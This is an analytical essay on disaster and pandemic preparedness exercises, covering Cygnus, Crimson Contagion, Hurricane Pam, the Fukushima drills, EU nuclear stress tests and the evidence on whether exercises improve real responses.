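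In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. Officials had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on excess deaths, but not the plans for expanding health and social care. Scotland, which tracked its progress separately, had eight lessons outstanding when the pandemic began.

Some ministers defended the diversion of staff. Oliver Dowden said Yellowhammer had made the country "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could redeploy. The Inquiry also heard that the government had increased its stocks of critical medicines and understood supply chains better. Hallett accepts these benefits but concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer.

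### What the exercises left out

Hallett identifies six limitations in the exercises themselves. The most important is that no exercise in any of the UK's four nations simulated a new infectious disease spreading on the scale of an epidemic or pandemic. Officials therefore never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. Cygnus also gave players no opportunity to stop or suppress the virus at the start, because its scenario opened in the seventh week, when they had to cope with the sick and the dead.

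Hallett's third criticism is that officials rarely asked "what if" questions. Alice covered a small outbreak of a new disease, and Cygnus a huge outbreak of a familiar one. The exercises took place eight months apart, but nobody in the health department or Public Health England combined the two scenarios and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

Exercises also did not adequately involve local authorities and voluntary organisations. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together the public services that respond to emergencies in an area, took part in Cygnus. Governments kept the findings from people who could have used them. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation took legal action in 2020, and it first heard of Alice in 2022, through the Inquiry. Its chief executive said that knowing about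 the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. Exercises did not routinely consider health inequalities either. Two experts examined material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

### Crimson Contagion and other American exercises

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. It ended with a four-day functional exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and dozens of local health departments and hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new strain of influenza back from China, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The organisers projected 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

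The department's October 2019 draft report became public the following March, when David Sanger and colleagues described it in The New York Times. During the exercise, federal agencies had disagreed about which of them was in charge. The government did not have enough money to respond to a severe pandemic, and the country could not manufacture enough protective equipment and other medical supplies. State officials had trouble finding out what equipment was available and how to request it. Cities and states had made different decisions about closing schools.

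Much of this happened again within months. In March 2020 FEMA, the emergency management agency, took over leadership of the federal response from the health department. States bid against one another for masks and ventilators, and school districts closed schools at different times. Congress had to pass emergency funding after the virus had arrived. An influenza exercise could expose these problems of money, supply and authority even though the real disease was different.

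Those draft findings do not include faulty test kits, another early American failure. The first kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, were faulty in February 2020, and the country lost weeks in which it could have been looking for the virus. The projected toll of 586,000 deaths is also poor evidence of foresight. Recorded American deaths from Covid-19 passed that number in the spring of 2021, but the projection was for a different virus and would have been a reasonable planning assumption even if no pandemic had followed.

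The Americans are harder to fault for inaction than the British, at least for this exercise. The draft report came only about three months before the first American case, too little time to build a factory for protective equipment, while the British had more than three years after Cygnus.

Event 201 is better known than Crimson Contagion because it took place shortly before Covid-19 and involved a coronavirus. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation brought together 15 people from business, government and public health in New York to discuss a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, the virus passed from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. Players discussed disrupted travel and trade, shortages of medical supplies, and false information online, all of which followed in 2020. The designers assumed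 that no vaccine would be available in the first year, but several countries began vaccinating against Covid-19 in December 2020.

After the outbreak in Wuhan, Johns Hopkins said the exercise had not been a prediction. The choice of virus needed no special foresight, because the World Health Organization had already listed SARS and MERS among the diseases that urgently needed research. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection.

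Dark Winter, held at Andrews Air Force Base in June 2001, simulated a smallpox attack on three American states. Former senior officials played the National Security Council, with the former senator Sam Nunn as president. They ran short of vaccine and argued with state governors about quarantine. The designers assumed that each early patient would infect ten others, a rate that some epidemiologists thought much too high. The government later bought enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, but the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that autumn make it hard to tell how much the exercise contributed. No smallpox attack has followed, so the scenario can't be compared with a real one.

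| Exercise | Foreseen | Missed | Known but not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, 2016 | Need for quarantine plans and more testing capacity | Spread beyond a few hundred people | Paper on South Korea and plan for quarantine |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Hospitals, social care and services for the dead overwhelmed | Early containment, mass testing, lockdown | 14 of 22 lessons incomplete in June 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Disputes over leadership, scarce supplies, uneven school closures | Failure of the first test kits | Most supply and funding problems, with about three months to fix them |
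| Event 201, 2019 | Disrupted trade, shortages, false information | A vaccine within a year | Little time to act before the outbreak |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Vaccine shortage and disputes over quarantine in a smallpox attack | Cannot be judged without a real attack | The government did buy more vaccine |

### Whether the exercises or the governments failed

One reading of this history is that the exercises exposed weaknesses that governments then failed to fix. Claas Kirchhelle, an expert witness on public health structures, told the Inquiry that the weaknesses of the British response were well known by 2020 and that warnings had gone unheeded. Hallett found the same problems recurring in exercises from 2003 to 2016. She believes Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had implemented the lessons and had a better system for following them up.

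The other reading is that the scenarios deserve more of the blame. British officials had learned from years of influenza exercises to treat a pandemic as something to endure, whereas officials in South Korea and Taiwan believed that the right infrastructure could halt a virus. Hallett attributes part of the British failure to "groupthink", a group's tendency to settle on a view without testing it. Kirchhelle and Jenny Harries, who led the UK Health Security Agency, both reject that explanation.

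If officials had implemented every Cygnus lesson by early 2018, care homes would have been better prepared when hospitals began discharging patients to them in March 2020, and the health service would have had better plans for expanding. That could have saved many lives. But the Cygnus lessons that Hallett describes are mostly about coping with mass illness. Implementing them would not have given Britain a way to test and trace on a large scale, and the virus would probably have spread about as fast.

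For hospitals and social care, the first reading is right. Evaluators found real weaknesses, and governments left most of them in place. For containment, the second reading is stronger. Exercises often raised testing, tracing and isolation, but none made officials work out how to do these things for a new disease spreading through the whole population. Even so, four months after Cygnus, which used an influenza scenario, ministers were discussing whether to keep people at home and whether to plan for other kinds of pandemic. Officials then left these ideas out of the readiness board's work plan, which was another failure to follow up.

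South Korea had learned from an outbreak that put thousands of its people in quarantine, and Taiwan from a serious SARS outbreak, while Britain had to learn from discussion exercises. Two countries are too few to show how much of their success in early 2020 came from that experience, but the contrast suggests that governments spend money more readily after a real emergency than after an exercise.

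Covid-19 confirmed that the weaknesses Cygnus found were real, but it did not show that the exercise would have produced a different verdict for a country that was ready. Almost any country would have been unprepared for a severe pandemic, so an evaluator who called every country unprepared would nearly always have been right. People looking back from 2020 are also more likely to notice the exercises that resembled Covid-19 than those that did not. Cygnus still gave a more accurate picture than the government's own claims. In 2018 ministers published a strategy that described British preparedness as "globally renowned", and the following year an international index ranked Britain second in the world.

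### The Inquiry's remedies and Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended that the four governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with each exercise running from the first outbreak through several waves. Each government should publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and an action plan that names who will do what within six months. The reports and plans should go in a shared online archive. Hallett also recommended regular reports to the legislatures, with deadlines for acting on recommendations.

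Hallett also recommended that red teams from outside government and the civil service question advice on emergencies and the design of exercises. These teams would include people without specialist knowledge, who might notice assumptions that specialists share. Expert "challenge groups" had already worked on the national risk assessments, but the officials who commissioned at least one group gave it a narrow remit and little say in what it examined. A red team with the same restrictions could not have asked why nobody was rehearsing the response to a new coronavirus.

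Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the first large trial of these ideas. A minister described it as the largest non-military exercise ever held in the UK (Parallel Parliament, 2026). *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*, a paper for the NHS England board (Marsh, 2025), described the design beforehand. Ministers would take part and activate COBR, and national health executives would play in three two-day phases. The organisers also asked all 38 local resilience forums in England to complete a workbook.

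The eight objectives addressed several of Hallett's criticisms. Players were to practise decisions about containing or controlling a pandemic, consider inequalities, and examine how to expand the necessary services. The exercise was also meant to test the response to false information. Marsh explained that the organisers had chosen elements likely to teach them something useful and were not assessing all the country's pandemic arrangements. A good result would therefore not have shown that Britain was ready. Examining how to expand a service is also much easier than expanding it, and a workbook cannot show how many tests a laboratory would complete in a day.

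A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that about 6,000 professionals took part in each phase of Pegasus. The organisers also held 16 focus groups and four population surveys, which involved 2,000 members of the public. Baroness Finn, an opposition peer, objected that the exercise took place on separate days over several months, whereas a real pandemic exhausts people because it never stops. The minister replied that the organisers had used focus groups and other methods to make it as realistic as possible, and that much of the purpose was to ensure the right people knew one another. That is a reasonable aim for training, but it does not answer Finn's objection about fatigue. Lord Scriven reported that local forums now understood their roles better but lacked the money to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus.

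The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published in March, used early findings from Pegasus and replaced the influenza strategy of 2011. The organisers of Pegasus had deliberately chosen a scenario unlike earlier pandemics, and the new strategy covers five routes by which diseases spread. The introduction gives the findings only in general terms. According to the introduction, Pegasus demonstrated the importance of cooperation between the four governments, and they would build on it by consulting a broader range of scientific advisers. The introduction does not show which parts of the response broke down, or whether officials had fixed the faults that Cygnus exposed.

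Those details should be in the full report, which the government promised for winter 2026. A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026. If it took place on time, Hallett's three-month limit expired by the end of November. The report had apparently not appeared by early December.

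## Exercises before Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima accident

In July 2004 more than 300 American officials met in Baton Rouge to plan for a hurricane that would flood New Orleans. Their scenario was close to what happened when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, but they hadn't finished preparing for it. In November 2010 the towns around Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant practised for an accident that ended when a generator came back on. Within four months an earthquake and a tsunami had cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. The accident they had rehearsed was too mild to teach them much about the real one.

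### Hurricane Pam

Hurricane Georges alarmed Louisiana's emergency planners in 1998 when it headed for New Orleans and turned away only at the last moment. Much of the city lies below sea level, and its levees would trap any floodwater that got in. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's investigation of Katrina, describes the delays that followed. In August 2000 the state asked FEMA for planning money and got no response. FEMA paid a contractor $97,000 in 2001 to gather information, but budget problems and staff changes held up the project. Money for an exercise came in 2004 and had to be spent by September.

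Planners normally write a plan, train people to use it and then test it in an exercise. This takes between two and a half and four and a half years, according to *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006), testimony to the Senate. Madhu Beriwal was president of IEM, which FEMA hired to run the Hurricane Pam exercise. IEM had 53 days, so the organisers used the exercise to write the plan. Because there was no finished plan to test, New Orleans could not pass or fail the exercise.

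The imaginary storm was a slow-moving hurricane of Category 3, the middle of a five-point scale. It dropped 20 inches of rain, pushed water over the levees and flooded the city to a depth of 10 to 20 feet. The organisers told participants to expect that 200,000 to 300,000 people would need evacuation after the storm struck, hospital generators would run out of fuel, and more than 60,000 people would die. A planning document from 2001, which assumed a similar depth of water, had estimated that 5,000 people in the city might die.

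### What the planners took for granted

The states had originally wanted to rehearse an evacuation from a hurricane that broke through the levees. FEMA found the proposal too expensive, so the organisers dropped evacuation, and the exercise assumed that state and local governments would evacuate people before the storm arrived. Witnesses told the Senate that other plans already covered evacuation. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), Senator Susan Collins said that the cuts had also made the simulated storm milder.

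The draft plan called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in position 50 hours before the storm to transport the people left behind. Planners had discussed transport in detail only at a workshop in late July 2005, after FEMA postponed an earlier follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. Workshop participants reported that their planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete, and the city's emergency chief warned that New Orleans lacked qualified drivers. When IEM delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck, no level of government had arranged the buses.

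Local officials also assumed that FEMA would bring food and water within two or three days. Walter Maestri, who ran emergency management in neighbouring Jefferson Parish, told investigators from the U.S. House of Representatives that substantial help took 11 days to arrive. People who had attended the exercise disagreed about what it had committed them to. Maestri thought the Pam documents made FEMA's duties clear, but Beriwal told the investigators that the plan was only a guide, which state and local officials were supposed to turn into detailed plans of their own.

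Other subjects, including security, command and communications, never got a workshop. The scenario assumed that 97% of communications would fail, but nobody had planned how to work without them.

Rescue crews did use one idea from Pam. They took people from flooded houses to the nearest high ground so that the boats and helicopters could go back for others. A second group was supposed to drive the survivors to medical centres. Thousands of people reached high ground, but many then waited for days without food or water because the ground transport was missing.

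### How Katrina differed

Beriwal gave the Senate a table comparing the projections with the real storm. The selection below uses a later death count, from the Independent Levee Investigation Team's *Findings and Recommendations* (2006).

| | Projected for Pam | Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| Water in New Orleans | 10 to 20 feet | Up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | Water flowed over them | They broke |
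| People in public shelters before the storm | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | Every medical facility in New Orleans affected |
| People who left before the storm | 36% | 80 to 90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | 1,293 by July 2006 |

The physical projections were good, but the projected death toll was 47 times too high. Beriwal credits the exercise with part of the difference, because the projection gave officials a strong reason to order people out. IEM had an interest in that conclusion, and Beriwal accepts that accurate forecasts and heavy news coverage also persuaded people to leave. More specific evidence comes from state officials, who told the House investigators that Pam had greatly improved their plan for turning every motorway lane outbound. But they had also revised that plan after traffic problems during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004.

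Evacuation can't explain the whole difference in deaths. By Beriwal's figures, 10% to 20% of people stayed, instead of the scenario's 64%, so three to six times fewer people were in danger. The scenario must also have overestimated the death rate among those who stayed by several times. Two days before the storm, FEMA warned in its briefing slides that Katrina would be worse than the projections.

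But the scenario was too optimistic about the levees. It assumed that water would flow over them and that they would stay standing. During Katrina, floodwalls along two canals collapsed before the water reached the top, and the lake kept draining into the city after the storm had passed.

### The drills around Fukushima

The nuclear emergency drill on 25 and 26 November 2010 was the twentieth of its kind in Fukushima. Matsumoto describes the scenario in *Perception, Participation, and Effect of Nuclear Emergency Response Drills*. Reactor 5 at Fukushima Daiichi lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically. The next day its cooling failed, which is a nuclear emergency under Japanese law. Workers then restored an emergency diesel generator, which ended the simulated accident.

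Few residents took part in the exercises. The organisers invited only some districts each year, and in 2003 they expected 25 people from one district of the town of Naraha and 10 to 15 from Tomioka. Residents later told Matsumoto that they had walked to a meeting point and waited for imaginary buses or watched volunteers hand out boiled rice. One said that nobody had believed an accident was possible.

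The real accident began with an earthquake at 2.46 p.m. on 11 March 2011. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) gives the sequence. The earthquake cut the plant's outside power lines. The largest waves arrived 51 minutes later and destroyed emergency generators, seawater pumps and electrical wiring. Reactors 1, 2 and 4 lost all power, including the batteries that ran the instruments. Reactor 3 kept its batteries for another day and a half. Fuel damage began in reactor 1 at about 6.50 p.m., little more than three hours after the tsunami, whereas in the November exercise cooling did not fail until the next day.

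Operators had to improvise in the dark, without working gauges or a manual for the situation, while debris blocked the fire engines. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the centre from which officials were supposed to direct the response outside the plant also had no power. The authorities enlarged the evacuation zone several times, so many residents had to move more than once.

An earlier Japanese drill used a more severe scenario than the one in 2010. The Japan Times' *Niigata holds nuclear disaster drill* (2002) describes an exercise at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. About 1,000 residents took part, and the scenario included a damaged reactor core and a leak of radioactive material. However, it involved only one reactor and did not include an earthquake that blocked roads or cut telephone lines.

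### Why nobody rehearsed a total loss of power

The Diet's commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006, five years before the accident, that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could knock out all its electricity.

The drills followed the same assumptions as the plant's design. Japan's 1990 safety guide did not require designers to consider a long loss of both mains and generator power, because workers could be expected to repair the lines or the generators. The 2010 drill scenario included such a repair.

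Engineers also tended to treat failures as independent. If two generators each fail to start once in every 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. But if the same wave can flood the basements where both stand, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of that wave. Neighbouring reactors can also fail together. A scenario with only one broken reactor assumes that the others can spare staff and equipment to help, which they could not do at Fukushima.

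Officials were also afraid of alarming the public. An earthquake had damaged the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant in 2007, and in 2010 Niigata prefecture proposed a drill that combined an earthquake with a nuclear accident. The national safety agency advised that this would cause unnecessary anxiety, so the prefecture rehearsed a nuclear accident in heavy snow instead. A realistic scenario would also have been awkward for the agency, prompting people to ask why the plants were still running without better protection. Haruki Madarame, who chaired Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, told parliament in 2012 that while world standards improved, "we wasted our time coming up with excuses" (quoted in Kingston's *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*).

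A harder drill might have led TEPCO to store spare batteries and portable pumps on high ground, and it would have given operators some practice at cooling a reactor without electricity. It would not have raised the sea wall or moved the generators. The government's Investigation Committee, in *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, blamed a combination of poor prevention, poor emergency preparedness and a poor response.

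Japan has since changed its exercise scenarios. The national exercise of November 2019 combined a natural disaster with a nuclear one, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan. Another exercise simulated emergencies at two power stations, Ohi and Takahama, at the same time.

### Europe's stress tests

The European Union responded to Fukushima with scenario stress tests of all its nuclear plants, and Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Regulators agreed on the method in May 2011. Each operator had to assess how its plant would withstand earthquakes and floods, including ones worse than it was designed for, and what would happen if it lost power, cooling water, or both. National regulators checked these assessments, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports in early 2012.

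Operators had to assume that one line of defence failed after another, however unlikely that was, and calculate how many hours they would have before the fuel was damaged. They did not have to explain how the power had been lost. They looked for "cliff edges", points where slightly worse conditions bring a much worse result, such as the height at which a flood reaches the switchgear. Japanese planners had been able to dismiss a total loss of power as too improbable to consider, and requiring operators to assume the failures removed that option.

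The European Commission reported in October 2012 that nearly every plant needed improvements, at a total cost of between €10 billion and €25 billion. Of 145 reactors, 54 did not meet current standards for calculating earthquake risk, and 62 did not meet those for flood risk. Emergency equipment at 81 reactors was not stored where it would survive widespread destruction. Operators of four reactors would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. National regulators nevertheless saw no technical reason to close any plant.

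This review found far more faults than the drills around Fukushima had. It left out sabotage and terrorism, which governments discussed separately and mostly in private, and it didn't cover evacuation or other emergency plans outside the plants. The reviewers visited only some of the plants, and they read procedures without watching a night shift carry them out, so the hours that operators calculated assumed a crew that made no mistakes.

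No plant in the European Union has since faced conditions like those at Fukushima. Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, has come closer. Russian forces occupied it in 2022, and the fighting has repeatedly cut off all its outside power, leaving diesel generators to run the cooling pumps. The tests didn't cover war, but a calculation of what happens when the power fails is useful whatever the cause. The generators have worked so far, and the reactors have been shut down for most of that time, which makes them easier to cool.

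### Crises that arrive together and don't end on time

In *What Joint Exercises Assume About How Crises Behave* (2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI, Prathap Latchmanan argues that military exercises assume crises come one at a time, are recognisable and end on schedule. According to Latchmanan, crises that compound one another break all three assumptions, and the reports that forces write on their own readiness cannot reveal the problem.

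The criticism was aimed at armed forces, but it closely fits the 2010 drill at Fukushima. In the drill, one reactor failed, the type of failure was obvious, and the accident ended on the second day. In March 2011, several reactors failed during a natural disaster, and operators could not tell how much water covered the fuel because their instruments had failed. American nuclear drills have had a similar weakness. They begin at about nine in the morning and end early enough for a review before people go home, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power and Emergency Preparedness*, while the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened in the middle of the night.

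Even if all twenty Fukushima drills had gone perfectly and had been independent trials, the response could still have had a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. That bound would apply only to accidents like the ones rehearsed.

The organisers of the Hurricane Pam exercise expected floods, failed communications, flooded chemical plants and exhausted rescuers all at once, and they thought parts of the region might be uninhabitable for more than a year. New Orleans suffered anyway, mainly because the work came too late. If FEMA had paid for the project when Louisiana first asked, in August 2000, even the slowest planning cycle Beriwal estimated would have ended by early 2005, before Katrina. Better scenarios would have helped more at Fukushima than in New Orleans, which needed buses to evacuate people.

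### Choosing cases after the event

The literature on exercises discusses Katrina and Fukushima because those disasters happened. FEMA had a list of 25 disasters to plan for, and it studied a hurricane in New Orleans first. IEM's contract also covered a great earthquake in the New Madrid zone, in the central United States. No such earthquake has followed, and few people now read what planners said about one. Counting only the scenarios that came true makes planners seem to have remarkable foresight, and this also applies to the pandemic exercises held before Covid-19.

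FEMA deserves some credit for ranking the 25 by risk and putting the right one first. But one correct pick is weak evidence that the ranking was good, especially since experts had worried about New Orleans for decades.

Selection also distorts the lessons drawn from failures. Investigators study places where the response went badly, find neglected warnings, and conclude that neglect caused the failure. They seldom check how many places neglected similar warnings and came to no harm. Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast from Daiichi, is a useful comparison. The prefecture's drills alternated between the two plants, and the same earthquake and tsunami struck both. Daini kept one outside power line, and its crews managed to cool all four reactors. The plants' drills differed little, and the surviving power line probably mattered much more to the outcome.

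Hindsight adds a second distortion. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it more likely than those who didn't. Readers who know about Katrina will likewise notice the flood in the Pam scenario and overlook the intact levees. Beriwal's comparison, for example, matches the collapse of a bridge west of New Orleans in the scenario with the collapse of a different bridge, east of the city, in the storm. Nobody had specified beforehand whether such a match would count as a correct prediction.

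A fair sample would start with a list of exercises compiled before anyone knew which scenarios would occur. Researchers would record each exercise's scenario and findings, and decide in advance how closely a real event must resemble the scenario to count as a match. They would then follow every institution on the list and similar institutions that had held no exercise. When disasters struck, assessors who did not know which institutions had held exercises would judge the responses, adjusting for the severity of each disaster. Even then, institutions that choose to hold exercises may be better run in other ways, so the best design would assign exercises at random.

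Measuring whether exercises help would also take many emergencies. If exercises reduced the share of badly handled emergencies from 60% to 40%, a large effect, researchers would need nearly 100 emergencies in each group, with and without exercises, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ordinary floods, chemical spills and hospital power cuts could provide that many.

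## Whether exercises improve readiness: reviews and participant surveys

Most research on whether exercises work comes from health services, where hospitals rehearse bombings, crashes and outbreaks often enough for researchers to study the effects. Participants generally like the exercises and learn more about their emergency plans. Few researchers have checked how the same people later performed in a real emergency.

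### What the studies measured

Reviewers usually classify the findings using four levels that Donald Kirkpatrick devised for judging training courses: reaction (whether participants found the training useful), learning (what they now know or can do), behaviour (whether they act differently at work) and results (whether the organisation does better, for instance by saving more patients). Some recent reviewers add a level between learning and behaviour for performance scored during the exercise, such as how many simulated casualties a paramedic sorts correctly.

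*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina et al., 2017), an early review, covered 86 studies, three-quarters of them American. Participants knew more about procedures after an exercise and felt more confident. Only a few studies reported any effect on a real response, and it was unclear whether the gains lasted.

Later reviewers found the same gap. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) screened 5,488 articles and kept 20. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of tabletop exercises that dealt with casualties before they reached hospital. A study can appear in several rows of the table.

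| What researchers measured | Full-scale exercises (Pek and colleagues, 20 studies) | Tabletop exercises (Prashanth and colleagues, 13 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reactions | 7 | 10 |
| Learning | 15 | 10 |
| Scored performance during the exercise | Counted as learning | 8 |
| Behaviour at work afterwards | 1 | 2 |
| Results for patients or organisations | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows make the evidence on tabletop exercises look better than it is. One of the two behaviour studies followed 16 Swedish doctors after a course, and the reviewers counted it because some of the doctors later took on jobs such as preparedness coordinator. Only one of the 13 studies, on the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, involved a real emergency. Among the studies of full-scale exercises, only one covered a real event, a shooting at a Colorado school six months after responders had rehearsed. Researchers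 recorded how long the responders took over their tasks and how many casualties died, but a single shooting can't show how the responders would have done without the rehearsal.

Studies of newer training technology also rarely measure effects outside the simulation. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* (Saouli, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 completed studies of virtual reality and similar tools. Fourteen measured performance inside the simulation, one measured behaviour at work, and none measured results for an organisation.

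The studies are also weak in design. All 20 in Pek's review were observational. The only randomised trial among the 13 tabletop studies involved 83 Thai paramedic students, whom the researchers tested again after one week. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) checked 15 papers against a standard list of quality criteria, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half. In many of the papers, the people drawing the lessons had developed the exercise.

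### Asking participants whether they are better prepared

To judge whether an exercise helped, organisers most often hand out a questionnaire at the end of the day. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes pandemic tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed that they were now better prepared for a health emergency. After *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings*, all 30 people who filled in the form said the exercise had made them readier, but another 22 participants did not fill it in.

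Participants can judge an exercise differently once they have had time to use what they learned. *Evaluation of a cross-border field simulation exercise* describes a live outbreak exercise held on the border between Kenya and Tanzania in 2019, with about 300 participants. Researchers surveyed 121 of them that year and 57 in 2022, after Covid-19 had reached both countries. In the later survey, 94% said the exercise had improved their understanding of emergency roles, but only 46% said their organisation was better prepared. Participants may have learned their own roles well while their organisations changed little. The later survey included only people who still had a working email address and replied.

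A survey before the exercise gives a baseline. Von der Forst, Germann and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of a full-scale mass casualty exercise on hospital staff*, questioned staff at Heidelberg University Hospital in summer 2023, before anyone knew an exercise was coming, and again after the exercise in November. They collected 669 usable questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 1, staff who had never taken part in an exercise rated their familiarity with the emergency plan at 0.36 before and 0.49 afterwards. Their knowledge of their own tasks, such as where to find equipment, hardly changed. They apparently learned from news of the exercise that a plan existed, but not what to do under it.

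Staff who had taken part in an exercise scored almost twice as high as those who had not, though keener or more senior staff may have been more likely to take part. The study had no comparison hospital, and von der Forst and colleagues accept that they cannot firmly attribute the gains to the exercise. The first questionnaire might also have contributed, since it told staff about the plan, and about a third of those who answered the second had also answered the first.

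### The Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Health staff in the city had held two exercises that March. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mostly commanders. A week later, Exercise Socrates simulated in real time a suicide bombing and a shooting at Manchester airport, with 187 casualties. Both exercises used a new plan that set in advance how many patients ambulances would take to each hospital.

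In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers, 79 of them in Manchester, who had responded to the 2017 terrorist attacks. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher than the other 50 did, averaging 3.61 against 3.06, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the two groups rated their own performance in the response almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94, and gave nearly identical marks to their organisations' command and coordination.

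The exercises may still have helped. With so few people, the figures are consistent with anything from a slight loss in performance to a gain of almost half a point. Staff who missed the exercises also worked beside colleagues who had attended, and they followed the plan those colleagues had tried out. If an exercise improves the whole hospital, comparing people within it will miss much of the benefit.

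The interviews provide better evidence. One clinician had learned during the exercises to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery on the night of the attack. Staff had found and fixed problems with the blood supply beforehand. Another interviewee said nobody would have used the new casualty plan without the confidence gained from Socrates. These accounts describe particular decisions, which investigators could check against hospital records.

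Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. That claim is too strong for a study that relied on what responders remembered three to seven months later. When the exercises took place, three of the researchers worked for the Public Health England department responsible for emergency response, though not on the teams that ran the exercises.

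The live exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the discussion, Elsa. Of the 28 respondents who attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who attended Elsa. But eight people attended both, and commanders may have had less to gain than the hospital staff who treated patients. The interval between the exercise and the response was also unusually short. One respondent, who had panicked for a couple of minutes before finding a card with instructions, could not say whether things would have gone as well six months after the exercise.

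### Better-run organisations may exercise more

Comparing whole organisations would capture benefits that colleagues share, but it introduces a different bias. Suppose that half of all hospitals are well run and handle 70% of emergencies properly, while the other half handle 40% properly. Suppose also that 80% of the well-run hospitals hold exercises, that only 20% of the others do, and that the exercises have no effect. The hospitals that hold exercises will handle 64% of emergencies properly, against 46% for those that don't. A researcher comparing the two groups would credit exercises with an 18-point improvement that came entirely from good management.

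Adjusting for staffing, budgets and past performance would remove some of this difference, but good management is hard to measure. English rules allow a better comparison. NHS England requires every hospital to hold a tabletop exercise each year and a live one every three years, so when a train crashes, some nearby hospitals will have held a live exercise last month and others more than two years ago. If the timing depends on the schedule rather than on how keen managers are, the hospitals that exercised recently should be no better run than the rest. The health service could ensure this by choosing the order at random. Such a study would measure how quickly the benefit of exercising fades, not the whole benefit, but no hospital would have to go without exercises.

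### Participants' ratings and observers' ratings

Surveys are inexpensive, so it matters whether participants can judge their own performance. Studies differ on whether people overrate or underrate themselves. *The evolution of self and hetero-evaluation of repeated high fidelity simulation scenarios*, a study of anaesthesia trainees who practised treating severe bleeding after childbirth, cites work in higher education where students generally underrated themselves and another study where trainees overrated themselves.

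*Simulation as tool for evaluating and improving technical skills* reports an experiment in which trainees in keyhole surgery and outside observers both scored the trainees' performance on five tasks, before and after practice. The scores agreed on four tasks. On the fifth, trainees gave themselves 7.3 before practice and 9.4 after it, while the observers gave them 10.8 and 14.8. A survey of the trainees alone would have shown about half the improvement that the observers saw on that task. A before-and-after comparison would cancel out a constant error, but the trainees underrated themselves more as they improved.

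Surgical tasks are much simpler than a disaster response, where nobody sees the whole scene. The closest evidence on disasters concerns hospitals' reports about themselves. Before the 2010 football World Cup in South Africa, Valesky, Roblin and colleagues, in *Assessing Hospital Preparedness*, compared what hospitals reported in an online tabletop drill with what an on-site survey found. The hospitals had understated the number of beds they could make available in an emergency, especially in intensive care. One would expect managers who wanted to look ready to overstate it. Since the bias can run in either direction, an evaluator cannot correct a survey by lowering every hospital's reported figures.

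### Recommendations that come back

If exercises lead to repairs, the same faults should appear less often in later reports. *Disaster Exercises to Prepare Hospitals for Mass-Casualty Incidents* (Verheul, Dückers and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 evaluation reports from Dutch hospitals for this pattern. Between each hospital's first and last report, the number of points for improvement rose in six categories, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The study could not establish that the crisis teams had learned anything. The count is a poor measure, though, because a harder scenario or a more observant evaluator will also produce a longer list. Only 30% of the points were linked to the exercise's stated objectives.

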